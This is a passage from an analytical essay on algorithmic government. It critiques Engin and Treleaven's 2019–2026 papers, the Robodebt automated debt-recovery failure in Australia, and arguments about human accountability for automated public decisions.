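This guarantee is also the main problem, because legislatures change laws all the time. Hassan and De Filippi point out that blockchain makes coded rules even more rigid, since no single party can easily upgrade the code or affect how it runs. If the council votes to raise the limit to £22,000 from April, staff can change one number in an ordinary program. In a smart contract, they can do so only if the designers provided for changes beforehand, for instance by letting the holder of a certain key replace the code. Whoever holds that key, possibly the mayor, can in practice alter the law without a vote. Without such a key, the council may be unable to carry out its own decision. The guarantee therefore conflicts with the council's authority, which should take priority in a democracy.

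Appeals cause less trouble when a law pays people than when it fines them. If a tribunal finds that Clara's grounds were reasonable, the council can pay her the £300. But the ruling may also change what the exception means for later applicants, and someone must then translate the judgment into code. A contract that collects fines could take money from a person's account before any hearing, and the person would have to sue to get it back.

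The legal force of such code is also uncertain. Ahma and Al-Saleh call it a fundamental question whether smart contracts are enforceable contracts or only parts of them. Courts need to establish who the parties to a private agreement were and what they intended, so the law has to recognise electronic signatures and time stamps. For a statute, judges would also need to know whether the enacted text or the code prevails when the two differ. The code would be an official's tool like any other software if the text prevailed, but if the code prevailed, most citizens would be unable to read the law they live under.

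A machine learning model could learn from past decisions which absences officials had accepted as reasonable, and apply that pattern to Clara. Hassan and De Filippi accept that learned rules can imitate some of the flexibility of legal language, but they also expect bias, and rules that change as new data come in. Two people with the same facts might get different answers a month apart, and neither could find out which rule had applied. The system would lose consistency, which is the best reason for writing law as code.

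Most of the benefits do not depend on a blockchain. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, collects definitions of "Rules as Code", the practice of drafting legislation, regulations and policy in a form that computers can read and use. Waddington, one of the writers it cites, does not tie the practice to any particular technology. A council could publish its grant rules as code, run them on its own server, send Clara's case to an official and still change the limit in April.

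### The four layers of 2025

In the Algorithmic State Architecture of 2025, Engin and Treleaven, with Jon Crowcroft and David Hand, returned to the question of how the parts fit together. This time they proposed an explicit stack whose layers are functions of government rather than families of technology. They took inspiration from the OSI model, which divides computer networking into layers, from the physical cable up to the application.

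| Layer | What it does | Example in the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation: digital public infrastructure | Provides shared identity, payment and data exchange systems | India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar |
| Intelligence: data for policy | Collects, combines and analyses data | Estonian software that predicts how unemployed people will find work |
| Process: algorithmic government | Automates or supports decisions, with human oversight | Singapore's tax system, which assesses risk and routes cases |
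| Service: GovTech | Delivers services to users, often with private firms | The UK's GOV.UK Notify and GOV.UK Pay |

In the heating grant example, the identity system and income records would belong to the foundation layer, and an estimate of how many people qualify would belong to the intelligence layer. The decision on Clara would belong to the process layer, and the app on which she reads it to the service layer. Higher layers also influence lower ones, since a popular app creates demand for better infrastructure. The term "algorithmic government", which covered the whole subject in 2019, now refers to one of the four layers.

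Engin and colleagues use Estonia as their example of building the layers from the bottom up. Its data exchange system, X-Road, connects separate databases so citizens give the state each piece of information only once. The unemployment software draws on more than 100,000 client records, and the tax authority fills in returns in advance. "Data embassies", which are data centres in allied countries, keep services running if there is a disruption in Estonia. Singapore is their example of developing all the layers at once, under strong central coordination and with much of the expertise inside government.

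India and the UK illustrate uneven growth. India's payment system handles more than 10 billion transactions a month, but its government is weaker at combining data across sectors. Agencies there introduced algorithms for benefits and eligibility without setting up transparency and oversight to match, and some high-profile failures hurt vulnerable people. The UK's well-designed services run on old, fragmented systems. Its catalogue lists 241 interfaces through which 34 departments' software can exchange data, but integration remains difficult. In January 2025 the government merged several digital bodies into an enlarged Government Digital Service to coordinate the work.

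Engin and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that the four cases validate the framework. They chose countries whose projects already spanned several layers, then described each project in terms of those layers. India seems to count against the idea of a chain, because its services did well even though the intelligence and process layers beneath them were weak. Engin and colleagues take this as confirmation that layers can mature at different rates. They describe the UK as an example of "top-down" innovation in one passage and of "middle-out" development in another. A framework this flexible can help a ministry look for bottlenecks, but it would be hard to refute with evidence from any country. Engin and colleagues acknowledge that their test was mainly retrospective and ask for studies that follow countries over time. A stronger test would be to predict from a country's weakest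 layer which of its projects will stall.

Blockchain had a part in three of the seven systems proposed in 2019, but it has almost disappeared from the scheme. The main text of the 2025 paper mentions it once, in a list of technical approaches to digital public infrastructure, and leaves out smart contracts. Engin and colleagues do not explain the change. One possible reason is that X-Road lets agencies share records without a central database, which was part of the appeal of ledgers, and does so without a blockchain. The rapid progress of AI after 2019 probably also drew attention away from blockchain.

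By 2026 the word "stack" had taken on a more political meaning. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), including Treleaven, argue that governments must attend to the "full stack", such as data, connectivity, cloud services, computing power and hardware supply chains. Private companies often control these, and a state that depends on them may lack the practical power to inspect or change the systems it governs with. Engin and Treleaven had welcomed government as a potential major client for the new technologies in their 2019 abstract, but by 2026 they were worried about how much it would depend on its suppliers.

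## Accountability, and how the paper has been used since

In the abstract of "Algorithmic Government" (2019), Engin and Treleaven do not mention dependence on suppliers, bias, privacy, opaque decisions, security failures or job losses, and they propose no safeguards. They come closest when they say that ledgers would store public records "securely", but they present this as an attraction of blockchain. An abstract of fewer than 200 words is a poor guide to a 13-page article, which may well discuss all of these dangers. But computer scientists deciding whether to work with government would not have learned about them from the abstract.

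Engin knew about some of them. In the Centre for Public Impact's *Digging into data science* (2017), Engin called the privacy and ethical problems of processing so much data "obvious drawbacks", and said people needed to know what was happening in policymaking and who was accountable for the decisions. Engin mainly proposed educating both civil servants and citizens. David Johnson of the UK's Office for National Statistics, who contributed to the same article, was more worried about removing people from decisions that affect individuals, which Australia had already begun to do.

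### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that looked for people whom Centrelink, Australia's social security agency, had overpaid in benefits. In late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The software compared the income in Centrelink's files with tax records and prompted the person to confirm or correct any difference online. It then calculated a debt and began to collect it. Henman's September 2017 paper, *The computer says ‘DEBT’*, describes a process that ran without any input from officials once it had started.

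The central mistake was income averaging. In an invented example, Sam earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and lived on benefits for the other half. The tax office has only his annual income, A$26,000. Robodebt divides this by 26, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. Sam truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights without work, but those reports now look false. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and nobody earning A$1,000 could get it, he appears to owe 13 times A$500, or A$6,500. A 10 per cent collection charge brings the bill to A$7,150.

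Averaging Sam's income misapplies the law, even though the tax record and the arithmetic are correct. Australia's Social Security Act tests income fortnight by fortnight for several benefits, so that people get help when they have little or no money coming in. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have the same annual income as Sam but no right to the benefit. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people who claim benefits move in and out of work.

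Robodebt could also count one job as two, doubling a person's recorded income, if the client gave Centrelink the employer's trading name and the employer gave the tax office its registered company name. Better name matching could have fixed that. Averaging was harder to catch by testing the software, because the code worked as designed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Australian government, reported that the system calculated correctly when it had the right data and used averages when data were missing.

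Centrelink officers used to check such discrepancies before anyone received a demand. Under Robodebt, the agency stopped these checks and, according to press reports that Henman cites, told officers not to intervene even when they suspected a debt was wrong.

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it, but Robodebt required the client to disprove it. Sam had 21 days to respond, after which the system treated its figure as correct. He might need evidence of his income from up to six years earlier, although Centrelink advised people to keep such evidence for only six months. The system did not use any payslips of his that Centrelink already had. By March 2017 the agency had sent 217,403 notices, more than 6,500 of them to out-of-date addresses, so some people could be given a debt without hearing about the discrepancy.

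Appealing was not much easier, because Sam could do so only through a web page that was hard to follow and sometimes did not work. If he phoned or went to an office, staff were told to send him back to the page. Centrelink did not explain how it had calculated the debt, so he had little basis for a challenge. It could also start collecting the money while he was still contesting the debt. An Australian Senate inquiry found that some people paid money they did not owe, and that enforced repayments left some unable to buy food for their children. Press reports linked at least one suicide to the stress.

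In January 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for Australia's Robodebt system, insisted that it was working. Hundreds of thousands of debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, to establish who was accountable.

The 2019 abstract contains no safeguards to test against this case, but acting on the concerns Engin raised in 2017 would have helped a little. Transparency would have helped most, because a letter setting out the calculation, A$26,000 divided by 26, would have shown Sam the mistake at once, though he would still have needed somebody with the power to correct it. Naming an accountable person would probably have helped less, since the minister was defending the system in public. Training officials to understand data would not have been enough either, because some officers already suspected errors and had orders to leave them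 alone.

The usual list of AI risks doesn't fit Robodebt well. The system could have passed a security audit, and a blockchain would have stored Sam's false debt unchanged. The most useful safeguard would have been to have a lawyer compare the averaging rule with the Social Security Act before the first letter went out. Officials could also have found the problem in a pilot by recalculating a few hundred debts from payslips.

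This evidence was available about 18 months before "Algorithmic Government" came out. *The computer says 'DEBT'* was a paper for the 2017 conference of Data for Policy, the organisation that Engin founded.

### Government through, by, with and of algorithms

Accountability is much more prominent in Engin and Treleaven's later work. Their Algorithmic State Architecture (2025), a four-layer model of the digital state, includes human oversight in the definition of algorithmic government. Engin and colleagues also add government of algorithms to government through, by and with algorithms. Government of algorithms means making rules for how people and software divide the work. Canada, for example, requires an assessment of how an automated decision system might affect people's rights, and the European Union's AI Act sets obligations according to risk.

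Robodebt is hard to place in this classification. It resembled automated tax processing, Engin and colleagues' example of government through algorithms, since dividing by 26 takes no artificial intelligence. But under government through algorithms, people are supposed to supervise the software directly. At Centrelink the software's decision stood unless a client managed to overturn it, so in that respect Robodebt was government by algorithms. In the classification, software tends to gain authority as it becomes more capable, but Centrelink gave a great deal of authority to a very simple program. Of the categories, Australia most obviously lacked government of algorithms.

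### The argument of 2026

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by Engin and sixteen co-authors, proposes ten principles of what it calls digital statecraft. It starts from two requirements, ability and legitimacy. Ability is the practical power to use digital systems, understand and inspect them, contest what their operators claim, enforce rules and adapt as the systems change. Legitimacy is the basis on which a government can justify its authority and answer for it. Engin and colleagues call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence".

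Robodebt is a fairly clear case of the first. For the second, Engin and colleagues use the example of Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. The banks complied, but regulators often lacked the technical skill to tell whether the models worked, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. A government is in a similar position if it publishes its algorithms but employs no one who can check them. Engin and colleagues trace much of the weakness to procurement, because an agency has lost control before the system is running if it cannot specify what it needs to inspect or challenge what a supplier tells it.

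Engin and Treleaven's account of legitimacy depends on a distinction between being answerable and being accountable. Software can be answerable in the sense that auditors can read its logs and measure its errors. Accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can punish, remove or overrule. In a parliamentary system, responsibility runs from the civil servant to the minister, then to parliament and the voters. This chain of responsibility breaks if the designer of a benefits system and the agency that bought it blame each other.

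A common answer is to have a "human in the loop" review what the software recommends. Engin and colleagues think this oversight is often only nominal, because the reviewer lacks the capacity or authority to disagree. If a proper check of a Robodebt letter took ten minutes, checking 20,000 letters a week would require about 90 full-time officials. Nine officials could get through them at a minute each, but they would mostly be approving letters without properly checking them.

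For some decisions, Engin and colleagues therefore want more than review. Their "non-delegable core" consists of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that depends on the circumstances. Bail, child protection and some welfare decisions are typical examples. A person must take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or checking afterwards is not enough. They argue, roughly, that governments owe the people they rule someone who can be held responsible, and that software cannot bear responsibility however well it performs. So a human must hold final authority and, in the most serious cases, make the decision.

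This does not depend on people being wiser than machines. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Better software might one day weaken that objection. Engin and colleagues leave open whether software makes good decisions. They also accept that a government can fail the public by refusing to use a system that would clearly help.

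Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules, so decisions under those rules are already human decisions. They reply that the serious cases are those the drafters did not foresee. In the invented heating-grant example, Clara, who had left the district to nurse her father, would be such a case if the drafters had never thought about carers. The second is that another AI system could check the first. They reply that this adds a step to the process but no one who can be responsible. The objection they take most seriously is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but say that it improves the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

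The argument is weakest in its last step, which moves from the claim that a person must answer for a decision to the claim that a person must make it. Engin and Treleaven themselves write that, before automation, ministers were personally responsible for every decision made under their authority, though ministers never saw most of those decisions. If a minister can answer for a clerk in a distant office, it is not obvious why the same minister cannot answer for a program, provided that the law says so and parliament enforces it. Engin and Treleaven could reply that the clerk was a responsible person too, but the claimant gains little from having two people to blame. Fair treatment is a better reason for involving a person than their argument about who can bear responsibility, because somebody facing the loss of a home or a child should be able to speak to someone who could decide differently.

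The boundary of the core causes a related difficulty. Meeting any one of the four criteria is enough, so coercive power alone seems to bring in every speeding fine. But legislators can fully specify the rule for fining people who drive above 70 miles an hour in advance, so the reply about unforeseen cases does not apply. Either the criteria need narrowing, or officials must personally decide millions of routine penalties, and their decisions would soon become nominal too. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work.

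Robodebt also doesn't quite fit what they call the accountability-capability paradox, in which better systems increase the pressure to defer to them because people can no longer second-guess the results. Robodebt was not a capable system, and a clerk with a calculator and payslips could have corrected it. Henman describes it as a major savings measure in the government's budget, intended to recover more money and cut operating costs. Governments may remove human checks because a system is good or because checking is expensive, and institutions designed to guard only against the first would have missed Robodebt, the worst example in the paper.

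Another part of the argument fits Robodebt better. Engin and colleagues extend the non-delegable core to harmful patterns that nobody could see in a single decision, which they say an institution with the power to correct them must monitor continuously. Their main example is content moderation, where millions of small decisions can together narrow what the public can read. One false debt at Centrelink might have looked like a clerical error. An office that counted how many debts proved wrong once people supplied payslips would probably have noticed the averaging problem within months, at far less cost than having an official decide every case. To correct the problem, the office would also have needed the authority to stop the letters.

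### Who cites the paper

Much of the traceable use of "Algorithmic Government" is by its own authors. In the 2025 paper, Engin and colleagues cite it, alongside other works, for the prospect that AI will reshape government and for the concept of algorithmic government. The 2026 paper cites it as one of two references for the claim that algorithms have expanded what governments can do, for example through more responsive services and better evidence for policy. A review of what governments were deploying in 2019 is weak evidence for that claim. The 2026 paper bases its argument about legitimacy on political theory and later work, including a paper by Engin and Hand on the non-delegable core.

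Other writers have made less use of it. *Cutting through Complexity* (2025), on how data science can help policymakers, cites it once, on the opening page. Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026), in a discussion paper for the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, borrow the paper's main title and list it in their bibliography, but the ideas they use come from the 2025 paper.

Henderson and Scrimgeour worry about a gradual drift from government with algorithms to government by algorithms, in which officials still sign decisions but software produces the reasoning. They adapt the four relations to describe this drift. In their version, "with" means that AI drafts or summarises and people decide, while "through" now refers to platforms such as a national services app instead of simple tools under close supervision. They want New Zealand to keep important decisions in the "with" category and to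 treat government by algorithms as an exception with strict limits.

To counter nominal review, they also propose that officials record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. This should make it harder to approve whatever appears on the screen. A caseworker who had written "no debt" next to Sam's name would at least have to explain a change of mind. The method takes time, and it would not help an official who had been ordered not to intervene. Henderson and Scrimgeour recommend human sign-off by named decision owners where rights are at stake, and contracts that let the government inspect a supplier's system and move it elsewhere.

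Sanchez-Graells's short review remains the clearest case of an outsider engaging with the content of the 2019 paper. He criticizes how the paper classifies government and what it leaves out about law and procurement. There appears to be no published critique of how the paper handles risk.
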